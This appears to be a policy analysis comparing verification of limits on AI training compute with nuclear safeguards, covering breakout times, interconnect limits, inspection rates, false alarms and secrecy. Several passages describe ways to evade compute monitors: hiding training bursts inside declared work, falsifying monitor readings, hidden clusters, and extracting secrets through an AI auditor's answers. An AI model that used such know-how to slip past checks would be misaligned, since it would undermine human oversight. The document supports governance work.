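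Suppose each of the 100,000 chips has a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and reaches 40% of it. Together they perform 10^20 operations a second:

10^26 / (100,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 11.6 days

A run of 10^27 operations would take about 116 days. That is close to the three or four months that outsiders usually estimate for the largest real runs, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

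The chip speed and the utilisation are both assumptions. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* rates NVIDIA's H100 at 1.98 × 10^15 operations a second with eight-bit numbers, and half that with 16-bit numbers. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would need about 15 days to perform 10^26 operations with eight-bit numbers, or 29 days with 16-bit numbers. Changing the utilisation has less effect. With the original chips, the same number of operations would take 13 days at 35% utilisation or 9 days at 50%.

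The largest sites are much bigger than this. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, would have the computing power of 1.1 million H100s from July 2026. By November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) placed it second by power, at about 946 megawatts, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described it as the world's largest by computing capacity. The table assumes 40% utilisation and, for Colossus 2, eight-bit numbers.

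| Chips diverted | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the 100,000-chip cluster | 23 days | 231 days | 6.3 years |
| All of the 100,000-chip cluster | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days |
| 5% of Colossus 2 | 2.7 days | 27 days | 266 days |
| All of Colossus 2 | 3 hours | 32 hours | 13 days |

The last row is an extreme case because Colossus 2 has several users, including Anthropic and the software company Cursor, who would notice if they lost access to their chips. Epoch AI also cautions that the buildings of a data center may not be networked together. Its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. An error of that size in computing capacity would put the 32-hour figure between 23 and 45 hours.

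Diverting 5% is more plausible for an operator who wants to stay unnoticed. Even under the most favourable assumptions tested on the A100, an energy balance could miss slightly more than that, 5.9%.

### How the terms compare with enrichment

Inspectors can count chips much as they count centrifuges, but a chip's output is harder to estimate than a centrifuge's. After years of inspections, analysts know roughly how much separative work an IR-1 centrifuge can do. A chip's useful speed depends on the operator's software, so it can rise without any change to the hardware. An operator who improved utilisation from 35% to 50% would shorten a training run by 30%.

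Switching a data center to a new use may also be faster and less visible than converting a nuclear facility. Iran took less than five days to reconnect two cascades at Fordow in January 2023, but inspectors could see the altered connection. The AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks may run experiments, train models and serve customers on the same hardware. An operator might only need to stop one program and load another, which could plausibly take hours. There is no good published measurement of how long this takes at a large site, and an unprepared operator might need much longer to get thousands of chips working together reliably.

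### Existing models as a head start

An operator can start from an existing model, as Iran could start from enriched uranium. Suppose a rule limits a model's total training to 10^26 operations, and the operator already has a lawful model trained with 9 × 10^25. The 100,000-chip cluster could perform the remaining 10^25 in 28 hours. In this example, 90% of the work is already done, compared with 97% for uranium enriched to 60%.

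Counting operations may understate the head start, because a relatively small amount of later training can add a lot of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

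In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from OpenAI's data that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from training done after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models. The data come from one company and a small test set, and a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens may have distorted the comparison. The data also omit the number of operations used in the later training, so they cannot show how many days a head start would save.

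Unlike a stock of enriched uranium, an existing model is not used up by further training. Iran could feed a kilogram of 60% enriched uranium into its cascades only once, but an operator can copy a model and start any number of training runs from it. The 2015 nuclear deal lengthened Iran's breakout time partly by limiting its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kg. A similar limit on models would be very hard to check, especially because developers publish the weights of some capable models.

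### The amount needed keeps falling

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends mainly on physics, but the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. A FLOP limit that leaves a year to respond when it is set may leave only a few months one year later, even if the operator has bought no new chips.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed for training. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, or falls 2.8-fold a year. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* examines how quickly the computation needed to match a capability falls once someone else has reached it. Its estimates range from 16-fold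 to about 60-fold a year, but they leave out many proprietary models because their training computation is unknown.

The next table applies these rates to a capability that needs 10^27 operations today, or 116 days on the 100,000-chip cluster.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time on the same cluster a year later |
|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 41 days |
| 4-fold | 29 days |
| 16-fold | 7 days |
| 60-fold | 2 days |

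The higher rates are much less certain, but they apply to the case that matters most for a cheater, who may only want to copy what a rival has already done.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 13-fold a year. This widely reported figure is unsuitable for this calculation because it measures the price of running finished models, which depends on competition and cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that algorithms accounted for only about a threefold yearly improvement once those other causes were removed. The 13-fold figure still matters to inspectors because it means that a forbidden model becomes cheaper to use once it exists.

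Progress may have sped up in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Log-perplexity, a form of pretraining loss for which lower is better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

This does not mean that the computation needed is now falling seven times faster, because loss also falls when a developer uses more computation. The LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and a large amount of unused computing power almost at once. This plausibly explains at least part of the change. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no clear acceleration in public records for seven problems,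 including file compression, chess programs and the training of small models, though public records would miss improvements that companies keep private.

Even at the slowest of these rates, governments would have to lower a threshold often. If the computation needed halves every eight months, a limit of 10^26 operations would, to cover the same capability, have to fall to about 3.5 × 10^25 after one year and 1.25 × 10^25 after two. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024. If both trends continued, the time the largest site needs to reach a given capability would fall by a factor of about nine each year.

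Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which would automatically account for better methods. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would therefore miss an operator who used reinforcement learning to improve a lawful model, as OpenAI did to improve on GPT-4o.

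### Limits on links, chips and cluster size

Governments could lengthen the breakout time by making civilian clusters physically worse at training. For example, they could limit data traffic between small groups of chips, since training needs far more such traffic than serving customers does.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested this idea in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. They estimated that training DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights, requires each group of chips to exchange very roughly 100 GB a second with the other groups. A group of 72 chips serving the same model to customers would need only about 1.4 MB a second.

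They then measured the traffic between two servers, each with two A100 chips. Training two smaller language models produced an average of 2 to 3 GB a second. Text generation produced about 10 KB a second, and image generation peaked at about 700 KB a second. Video generation produced less traffic than image generation because the chips spent longer computing between transfers. A limit of 1 MB a second would have allowed all the customer work they tested while making the training impractically slow.

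Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest that a reasonable limit might slow training about 100-fold, so the 12-day run would take more than three years. Training methods that need less communication weaken such limits, although the monitor still detected the one method the researchers tried.

Inspectors would need more evidence than these tests provide before they could rely on such limits. Four chips are too few to represent a large cluster, and the researchers estimate that a limit of 1 MB a second would be slightly too low for 72 chips serving DeepSeek-R1. Loading a model onto the servers also exceeded the limit, so honest operators would need an exception or a supervised way to load models. The monitor was ordinary software on the operator's own machines, and the researchers acknowledge that an operator could easily falsify its readings. They did not test reinforcement learning, which consists largely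 of inference and may fit within the limit.

A limit on links also does not prevent training inside a group. At the speed and utilisation assumed above, a group of 128 chips would take about 25 years to perform 10^26 operations, but only nine days to perform 10^23, the American order's threshold for biological models. The method could therefore protect strongly against a frontier run but hardly at all against a small specialised one.

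A data center could also be fitted with chips that can only run finished models. Scher and Thiergart list these inference-only chips among the technologies that developers would need to start work on early. To train a model, the operator would have to replace the chips, which would take much longer than changing software and be easier for inspectors to notice. But the site could still produce data for training a model elsewhere, such as text or attempts at tasks for reinforcement learning.

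The simplest measure is a cap on cluster size. A site with 5,000 of the chips in the example would need 231 days to perform 10^26 operations, the same as a 5% diversion from the larger cluster. The cap works only if sites don't combine their computing. Scher and Thiergart warn that they might, so inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites.

### How often would inspectors have to visit?

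If governments wanted at least half of the breakout time to confirm a violation and respond, inspectors would have to visit the 100,000-chip cluster every six days to guard against all of it being diverted to a training run of 10^26 operations. They would have to visit Colossus 2 every 16 hours. If they visited Colossus 2 at random times, averaging once a week, the chance of a visit during a 32-hour run would be less than one in five.

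For a 5% diversion at the smaller cluster, one visit every four months would meet the same standard. But this slower diversion is harder to spot during a visit, because 95% of the chips would be doing what the operator declared. To catch it, inspectors would need better records of what every chip did between visits.

At the largest sites, visits alone would be too slow, so inspectors would need instruments that report continuously. In small trials and simulations, the sensors tested in 2026 took between a few seconds and a day to raise an alarm, which would be fast enough for most of the runs in the first table. But an alarm one day into a 32-hour run would leave eight hours for a response, and governments usually need weeks or months to agree on one.

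Physical limits could provide much of that time. An operator whose network links were restricted would first have to remove the restriction or accept a much slower training run. Inspectors could seal the network equipment, put cameras on it and visit to check that nobody had rewired it. How often they needed to visit would depend mainly on how quickly the operator could replace the equipment, which researchers have not yet measured at a realistic scale.

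### What the sum leaves out

The formula assumes that the operator already has the training data and knows how to use it. Data can matter more than the design of the model. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times more efficient over that period, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. The same proportions may not hold for frontier models, whose training takes millions of times more computation.

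A company that already develops frontier models would have most of the data and staff before it decided to break the rules, so an estimate of how quickly it could convert a cluster can reasonably leave out the time needed to gather them. A cloud company that only rents out chips might need months or years to assemble both.

Failed runs and experiments also take computing time. Final training runs accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. If a forbidden project had the same proportions, the whole project, including its 12-day final run, would take about four months on the same cluster. The operator could shorten this by doing the experiments beforehand as lawful research, so 12 days remains a sensible worst case.

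Adding chips cannot shorten a run indefinitely either, because each training step depends on the one before. In one project described earlier, a round of reinforcement learning took 15 to 20 minutes. A thousand rounds would take 10 to 14 days, and extra chips would help only if they made each round faster or reduced the number needed. The formula therefore probably underestimates how long the operator would need at the largest sites.

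Governments would also have less time to respond after a training run than after enrichment. Iran would still have needed months to build a weapon after enriching the uranium, but an operator can copy a finished model almost at once. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, about 810 GB, could cross a 100-gigabit-per-second network link in just over a minute. Whoever received them would still need chips to run the model, so governments could try to restrict its use.

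## Can inspectors check without learning secrets, and what follows an alarm?

Nuclear inspectors can check a great deal without learning secrets, mainly by using instruments that reveal only the answer to one narrow question and by limiting what they see on site. Engineers have proposed similar methods for AI data centers, but nobody has tested a complete system. In both fields, most alarms will probably have innocent causes, so inspectors can use an alarm to start an inquiry but not to accuse anyone.

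### How inspectors got into the cascade halls

Centrifuge designs are valuable to the companies that own them and would help another country build an enrichment plant. IAEA inspectors come from many countries, so a careless inspection could spread the technology that safeguards are meant to contain.

Under the standard safeguards agreement, which the NPT Briefing Book's *IAEA Safeguards* (2026) reprints, the IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs, and may share the details only with its Board and with staff who need them. If a state considers a drawing especially sensitive, inspectors study it on the state's premises and leave it there. The state can have a separate accounting area drawn around a secret process step, so that inspectors can measure what enters and leaves that step. It can also reject individual inspectors, although the Board may take up repeated refusals.

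In November 1980 six holders of centrifuge technology set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project with the IAEA and Euratom to decide whether inspectors could enter the cascade halls (Menzel 1984, *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*). After two and a half years, they settled on the limited unannounced visits that inspectors still make.

According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, the project also recommended a simple test inside the halls, in which a detector would show only whether the gas was enriched to less than 20%. Swindle (1985), in *Application of the Limited Frequency-Unannounced Access Strategy Measurement Technology*, describes a gamma-ray method for making this check from outside a cascade's main pipes.

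A yes-or-no test reveals less than a full measurement, but it also misses more violations. A plant that had declared 5% enrichment could produce 19% and still pass, so inspectors still needed the cylinder measurements to catch smaller excesses over the declared level.

The Additional Protocol later introduced managed access, which also covers places outside the declared plants. At a state's request, the IAEA agrees to arrangements that protect commercial secrets or information useful for making weapons. For example, the state might cover a machine or switch off a screen. The arrangements must still let the IAEA obtain "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

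### Yes-or-no answers about warheads

Warheads are a harder case because the object inspectors need to check is itself secret. U.S.-Russian treaties have counted warheads indirectly, through the missiles and bombers that carry them. Yan and Glaser (2015) point out in *Nuclear Warhead Verification* that a limit on all warheads would require inspecting individual ones.

*The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, a conference version of that review, describes two methods. One, an attribute check, tests whether an object has certain properties. A Russian system built with American support tested whether the object contained plutonium, whether there was more than 2 kg of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. This test can confirm that an object contains bomb material, but not that it is a bomb, because a plain 3 kg lump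 of weapons-grade plutonium would also pass.

A template check compares the object's radiation with a recording from a reference warhead. It can identify a particular type of weapon and is generally harder to fool. It also needs little data. One American system uses only 16 gamma-ray readings, each from a different energy range (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020, *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*).

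With either method, the instrument must measure something secret. Designers therefore put it behind an information barrier, which processes the measurement internally and displays only "yes" or "no". The inspectors may worry that the barrier has a trapdoor that makes it approve fakes, and the host that it has a hidden channel that leaks the design. Resolving these worries takes time. The Russian system began under an initiative that ran from 1996 to 2002, and its builders demonstrated it to a joint audience in 2009.

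Researchers at Princeton proposed a way to check a warhead without recording its secret design. The host preloads the detectors with the negative of the warhead's neutron image. The inspectors then send neutrons through the object. If it is genuine, the image and its negative cancel out, so the inspectors see a blank result and learn nothing about the design. The method was still at the proof-of-principle stage when Yan and Glaser wrote about it.

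None of these precautions shows that the reference warhead is real. A host that supplied a fake reference and matching fakes would pass every comparison, and the inspectors could not open the reference to check. Yan and Glaser suggest choosing the reference at random from warheads deployed on missiles, which is sensible because a state that put dummies on its own missiles would weaken its defences. Both sides would then have to protect the reference, or the recording made from it, between inspections.

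Kimpson compares this problem to recording a data center's declared work, which an operator can corrupt by secretly training a model at the same time. In one test, the alarm threshold was based on 340 five-second readings of honest work. Adding 18 readings of training, or 90 seconds, made the monitor miss one hidden run completely. A data center has no obvious equivalent of the deployed missile, where the operator has its own reasons to be honest.

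### What each check could expose in a data center

AI developers want to protect their weights, source code and training data. Data centers also hold conversations belonging to customers who never agreed to an inspection. Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which the verifier is a rival government working with its own companies to steal all of this.

Baker is optimistic about secrecy partly because the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. But that optimism also depends on finding a way to inspect chips without revealing secrets.

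| Check | What the equipment handles | What the verifier receives | What might leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power readings | Electric current | The readings | The kind of work, perhaps the model's size |
| Network records | All traffic on the monitored link | Hashes of the traffic | How busy the link is |
| Re-execution | Weights, software and customers' text | A brief result | Facts chosen by a dishonest verifier |

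Power readings can be commercially useful even though they contain no text or weights. Kimpson's recordings show whether a chip is reading prompts, writing replies, sitting idle or training. A competitor with such readings from every chip could estimate how busy a company's service was and see when the company started a new training run. Kimpson did not test whether the current also reveals a model's architecture or weights.

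Readings from inside the chip may reveal more. Cankaya describes an AI inspector, built by Hausenloy and Li, that used power, memory, clock speed and temperature data to classify both the type of work and the model's size. One precaution would be to send the verifier only alarms, as Cankaya proposes for sensors that detect hidden radio or sound signals. This could also work for power probes, but both sides would have to trust the device that triggers the alarms, as they do with a warhead information barrier.

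In Cankaya's design, network taps send the verifier only hashes, but the number and timing of the hashes could still reveal the volume of traffic. The operator can hide the exact timing by relaying the hashes in batches or at random intervals. A copy of the relayed signal goes back to the tap so the verifier's equipment can check that the operator has not altered the hashes.

Re-execution carries the greatest risk, because the sealed environment has to handle the weights and the customers' text in readable form. Cankaya aims to keep leaks from the operator's own servers below the level of kilobits a second, not to stop them all, but warns that even a few bits from the sealed environment could matter. That environment contains the verifier's own computers, which could be programmed to leak selected bits.

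The verifier could program its computer to give a wrong result whenever a conversation mentions a certain submarine. The computers would then disagree, the environment would release nothing, and the verifier would learn from the missing result that the submarine had come up. Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on such faults. The environment might also fill only three server racks, which guards could watch much more closely than a whole data center.

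Many short answers can also reveal secrets when combined. Cankaya cites *Agentic Witnessing*, a protocol in which an AI auditor reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits, so a thousand well-chosen questions could extract up to 2,000 bits, enough for seven 256-bit encryption keys. The parties would need to control the questions as well as the answers.

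### Three thousand false flags

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 3% of readings from permitted work as training, about the rate Rahman and Tajdari measured. If it watches 100,000 chips doing only permitted work, it will flag about 3,000 of them in each round of readings. With a new round every 30 seconds, that comes to about 8.6 million false flags a day.

Suppose 100 of the chips are training a forbidden model and the classifier flags 99 of them. It will also flag about 2,997 chips doing permitted work. Any one flag then has only about a 3% chance of being right, so it is too weak to support an accusation.

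Repeated readings help a lot if the errors are independent. Kimpson's monitor starts an alarm only when three out of five consecutive readings look wrong. At a 3% error rate, the chance of this happening to an honest chip in any one group of five is:

10 × 0.03³ × 0.97² + 5 × 0.03⁴ × 0.97 + 0.03⁵ ≈ 0.026%

That is about 26 chips instead of 3,000. But each day has 576 separate groups of five readings, so the site would still produce about 15,000 false alarms a day. Requiring all five readings to look wrong would reduce this to between one and two a day, but would also make short bursts of training easier to hide.

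In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. If 3% of the chips run an unusual but legal program that resembles training, the classifier may flag the same 3,000 chips no matter how many readings the verifier takes. Errors can also cluster by day. Kimpson's monitor flagged 0.1% of idle readings one day and 9% the next.

The total number of flags is also informative, but it has the same weakness. If errors were independent, the count at an honest site would stay within about 110 of 3,000 in 95% of cases. Secret training on 5,000 chips would raise it to about 7,800, far outside that range. An innocent software update on 5,000 chips might do the same if the new program happened to look like training.

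A better way to reduce false alarms is to follow up with a check that fails for different reasons. An unusual program may confuse a power classifier, but there is no particular reason to expect its network records to disagree with the declaration. If those records cleared 99% of the innocent chips, 3,000 flags would fall to 30. The verifier could then re-execute some of the work from those 30 before sending anyone to the site. Software could handle most of these steps if both sides had agreed on them in advance.

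### From an anomaly to the Board

The IAEA's glossary distinguishes several kinds of problem. An implementation issue is anything that needs clarification or follow-up. A discrepancy is an inconsistency in the records, or between the records and what inspectors saw. An anomaly is an unusual condition that might result from diversion or misuse, or that limits the agency's ability to reach a conclusion. Examples of anomalies include an unreported change to a plant (as at Fordow), a large gap in the material balance, and signs of tampering with a camera.

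*Quality assurance measures applicable to IAEA anomaly and discrepancy resolution*, a technical report on how the agency handles anomalies and discrepancies, notes that they "normally result from innocent causes". An anomaly is therefore a reason to investigate, and Kimpson proposes treating data center alarms the same way.

The IAEA first asks the state to explain or clarify its reports. Inspectors can also examine the plant's records and measure the material again. If the explanations and routine visits are not enough, the agency can seek a special inspection, which may go beyond the usual places. It must first consult the state and get its agreement to the extra access. If the state refuses, the director general can take the matter to the Board. If the Board considers action by the state "essential and urgent", it can demand that the state act without delay, even while a formal dispute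 continues.

Under the text of the agreement in the NPT Briefing Book, the Board can act without proof of diversion if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has taken place. Before acting, it must consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. It may then report the matter to the UN Security Council. A state can take most disputes about the agreement to arbitration, but not this finding.

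This is a good rule, because otherwise a state could protect itself by destroying evidence or keeping inspectors out. Inspectors can report what they measured and what they could not verify, but the rule leaves the final decision to the governments on the Board, whose alliances may influence them.

### Who decides whether a mismatch was a fault?

For data centers, nobody has yet worked out what should happen after a failed check. Cankaya calls this partly a political question and leaves it outside the proposed design. A check could fail because of cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that changed one bit in memory. The system will deter very little if the operator can dismiss every failure as a malfunction, but if the verifier treats every bug as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement.

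Cankaya borrows a condition for deterrence from cryptography:

Chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

Suppose the checks detect 90% of violations, but the operator explains away four out of five detected violations as malfunctions. The chance of being caught is only 18%. Better sensors could raise this to 20% at most, whereas better investigation could raise it to as much as 90%.

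Investigators would need to know how often checks produce mismatches at honest sites. If trials showed one innocent mismatch in every 10,000 checks, then 3,000 checks at an honest site would produce three or more mismatches only about 0.4% of the time. Three mismatches would justify a serious inquiry but would not prove cheating, because one faulty software version could have caused all three.

The sealed environment releases nothing unless all three parties' computers agree, which creates a more awkward problem. A guilty operator could program its computer to disagree whenever the evidence was incriminating, and a dishonest verifier could cause a disagreement to extract a secret. Each would blame the other, and the third party's computer might show which side caused the disagreement. But the third party would then in effect be the judge, and rival states would have to agree on who that third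 party is before the first dispute.

An agreement would also have to specify what happens to the chips during an inquiry. The IAEA took about two months to finish its questions about the Fordow particles, and a large cluster could complete a forbidden training run in that time. The operator might have to pause the suspect chips and preserve their records, much as the IAEA's Board can demand urgent action during a dispute. A pause would be expensive, and a rival could abuse the power to order one, so it should follow only after independent checks have failed. The operator would also have to keep the records for a long time. States must keep nuclear accounting records for at least five years, but storing a data center's traffic for that long could be a much greater burden.

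Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on steps that gradually reveal more information and always end by attributing the problem to error or malice. The IAEA's Board doesn't have to establish that much, and doing so may be unrealistic, since a competent cheater would try to make a violation look like a fault. The nuclear rule seems more practical. Under it, an operator that repeatedly failed to produce its records or explain its mismatches would be in breach, whatever the cause. This might hurt some honest operators with unreliable equipment, but they could avoid it by fixing the equipment.

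Someone would still have to apply the rule. Most of the 35 countries on the IAEA's Board have no direct stake in a given case, but in an agreement between two rivals, each government would judge its competitor's excuses unless both had accepted an outside panel.

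## Which rules on AI computing could be verified, and who disagrees?

A limit on how many chips an operator has would be the easiest rule to verify. A rule allowing only approved models and uses would be the hardest. A ban on training at named sites, a limit on the size of training runs, and a register of large runs fall in between. Researchers disagree about how soon states could verify the harder rules, and hidden data centers are a serious problem even for a chip limit.

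### Choosing rules that are easy to check

Governments can make inspectors' work easier by choosing carefully what to forbid. Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, inspectors had to measure the enrichment level at Natanz. At Fordow, where the deal banned uranium enrichment, they only had to check whether the cascades contained any uranium gas. A small measurement error could hide a violation at Natanz but not at Fordow.

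The closest equivalent for AI is a data center whose chips stay switched off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes this as a fallback for sites where monitoring leaves too much doubt. An electricity meter can easily show that a chip has drawn no power, even though it cannot reliably show how much computation a busy chip has done.

Such rules also block civilian uses. The ban on enrichment at Fordow stopped Iran from making even reactor fuel there, and a data center with its chips off cannot serve customers. Easy detection does not guarantee compliance, since Iran openly resumed enrichment at Fordow in 2019.

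A promise to do something is often easier to check than a promise not to do something. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule that companies must run the model they claim to run, not a cheaper one. A verifier could check this by sampling the declared work, without searching for undeclared work. Harack and colleagues think states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a common goal, because members of a joint institution usually get enough information to see how it uses the resources.

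### Five rules, from easiest to hardest

| Rule | Evidence the verifier needs | Most serious gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on cluster size | A count of declared chips, and assurance that no large cluster is hidden | Hidden clusters |
| No training at named sites | Signs of any training at those sites | Work that supports training elsewhere |
| Limit on training computation (a FLOP threshold) | All the computation behind each model, including earlier runs | No reliable way to measure computation |
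| Register of large training runs | The same, plus proof that each entry is accurate | Unregistered runs |
| Only permitted models and uses | A record of what every chip ran, and why | No complete system exists to produce the record |

A cap on cluster size comes first because inspectors can check it without knowing what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier ask for declarations of who owns which chips, then focus on confirming there are no large undeclared clusters. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could start immediately if inspectors had access to the data centers.

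Baker and colleagues describe a cap on the total computing power an operator owns. This cap is easier to check than one on each site, because inspectors would not have to find out whether the operator had linked several small sites for one training run.

To verify a ban on training at named sites, inspectors need to know only in broad terms what the chips are doing. All training would be a violation, so they would not have to measure the size of a run or trace the history of a model's weights. The operator could make the ban easier to check by installing slow network links or by locking the chips into groups too small for practical training.

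However, a site that obeys the ban can still produce data for training a model elsewhere. Baker and colleagues consider the distinction between training and inference too coarse for most of the rules they study, especially as synthetic data becomes more important.

A FLOP threshold applies to a model wherever developers train it, so the verifier has to add up all the computation that went into it. The operator could split a training run among several sites or start from an existing model. Ansari found that the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union had relied on developers' own figures without an independent technical way to check them.

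Operators have less reason to hide large runs under a register than under a ban, because a register allows such runs. But to know that the register is complete, the verifier must be able to find any unregistered run above the size limit, which is as hard as enforcing a ban. The verifier must also check that the entries are true.

The revoked American order of 2023 is a partial precedent. It covered large training runs, as well as cloud companies' clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second. Ansari takes the order as evidence that governments can administer this kind of reporting, but notes that nobody has tested how accurate the reports would be if a company tried to cheat. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification.

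A verifier would have to know far more to enforce a rule about permitted models and uses. Cankaya lists some rules that the United States, China and others might agree on. Developers would need approval before using an AI system, even internally. Nobody could use one for blacklisted purposes, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. Models would also have to write out their reasoning in a form human supervisors could follow.

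According to Cankaya, the hardest violation to catch is the secret use of an approved model for forbidden work. Cankaya argues that a system able to detect this could also detect unapproved models and secret training. If so, states that could enforce the hardest rule could use the same equipment to enforce most of the easier ones at declared sites.

### Are totals enough?

Cankaya considers totals, such as the amount of computation used to train a model, too coarse for enforcing detailed rules. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board says states can verify some totals now or will be able to soon.

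These positions are compatible because the Board describes what states could measure, while Cankaya describes what they would need to know. Counting the chips at a declared site is enough to verify a size cap, but it doesn't help detect AI-assisted fraud. Cankaya's argument therefore supports choosing simpler rules as much as it supports building a more ambitious system. Cankaya asks readers whether trying to identify every pass through a model is "trying too much".

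### How ready are the methods?

Harack and colleagues are among the more optimistic researchers. They think a few years of serious effort would be enough to make rules on data centers verifiable, but they expect rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain very hard to verify.

They reach their conclusion about data centers from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers can spread training over several data centers with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can do. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI secretly, and that a treaty might have to cover those uses too. These assumptions make their optimism more persuasive, but it still depends on the serious effort, and grants of a few million dollars a year fall well short of that.

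Baker and colleagues are more guarded. Although they found a plausible answer to every problem they identified in their six layers of verification, they write that many of the technologies have "yet to be built or stress-tested". They add that operators could probably get around the chip-based and external devices until researchers make substantial progress.

The two groups differ mostly in emphasis, which is not surprising, since Miles Brundage co-wrote both reports. Aaron Scher co-wrote one report with Harack and colleagues and another with Thiergart, and gave Cankaya feedback. The general agreement that verification is possible therefore comes from a small circle of people, and is weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

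In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, the Chinese researcher Dong calls for tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Dong says that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data, although such proofs cannot rule out unrecorded work.

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by 12 Chinese and Western researchers. It examines how governments could turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, a promise to keep no more than 10,000 chips at a site is specific enough for an inspector to check, unlike a promise to develop AI responsibly.

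Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and consider how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. They don't present any of this as ready to use. The methods vary in maturity, and finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and companies. The paper is good evidence that researchers from both sides can work on verification together, but not that either government would accept the result.

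### What if the chips are hidden?

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, support controlling AI hardware but give strong reasons to doubt that compliance could be fully verified. They divide verification into keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that an operator has hidden. They think inspectors could manage the first two even if the rules covered fairly small clusters, but that finding hidden chips becomes impractical as the sites get smaller.

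The detection limit is about 10,000 H100 chips, which draw roughly 10 megawatts. A site of that size needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, a program searching satellite images for data centers found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

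These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. Sales records would help, but about a million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips might still be unaccounted for.

Two of the reviewed proposals would cap a cluster's speed at 10^19 or 10^20 operations a second, about the speed of 10,000 or 100,000 H100s using 16-bit numbers. A cheater might therefore be able to hide a cluster as large as the cap allows.

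For a FLOP threshold, the damage depends on where governments set the limit. The table assumes 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation.

| Limit on training computation | 1,000 hidden H100s | 10,000 hidden H100s | 100,000 hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations | 3 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10^24 operations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 operations | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
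| 10^27 operations | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |

Two of the proposals would set a limit of 10^27 operations. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need eight years to reach that limit, so intelligence agencies could find it first. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit the same cluster could reach in three days. It would also limit further training of existing models to 10^23 operations, which about 100 H100 chips, the number that fits in a container, could perform in a month.

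A loose limit is therefore much easier to verify than a strict one. But hidden sites would become a bigger problem each time governments lowered the limit to keep up with better algorithms.

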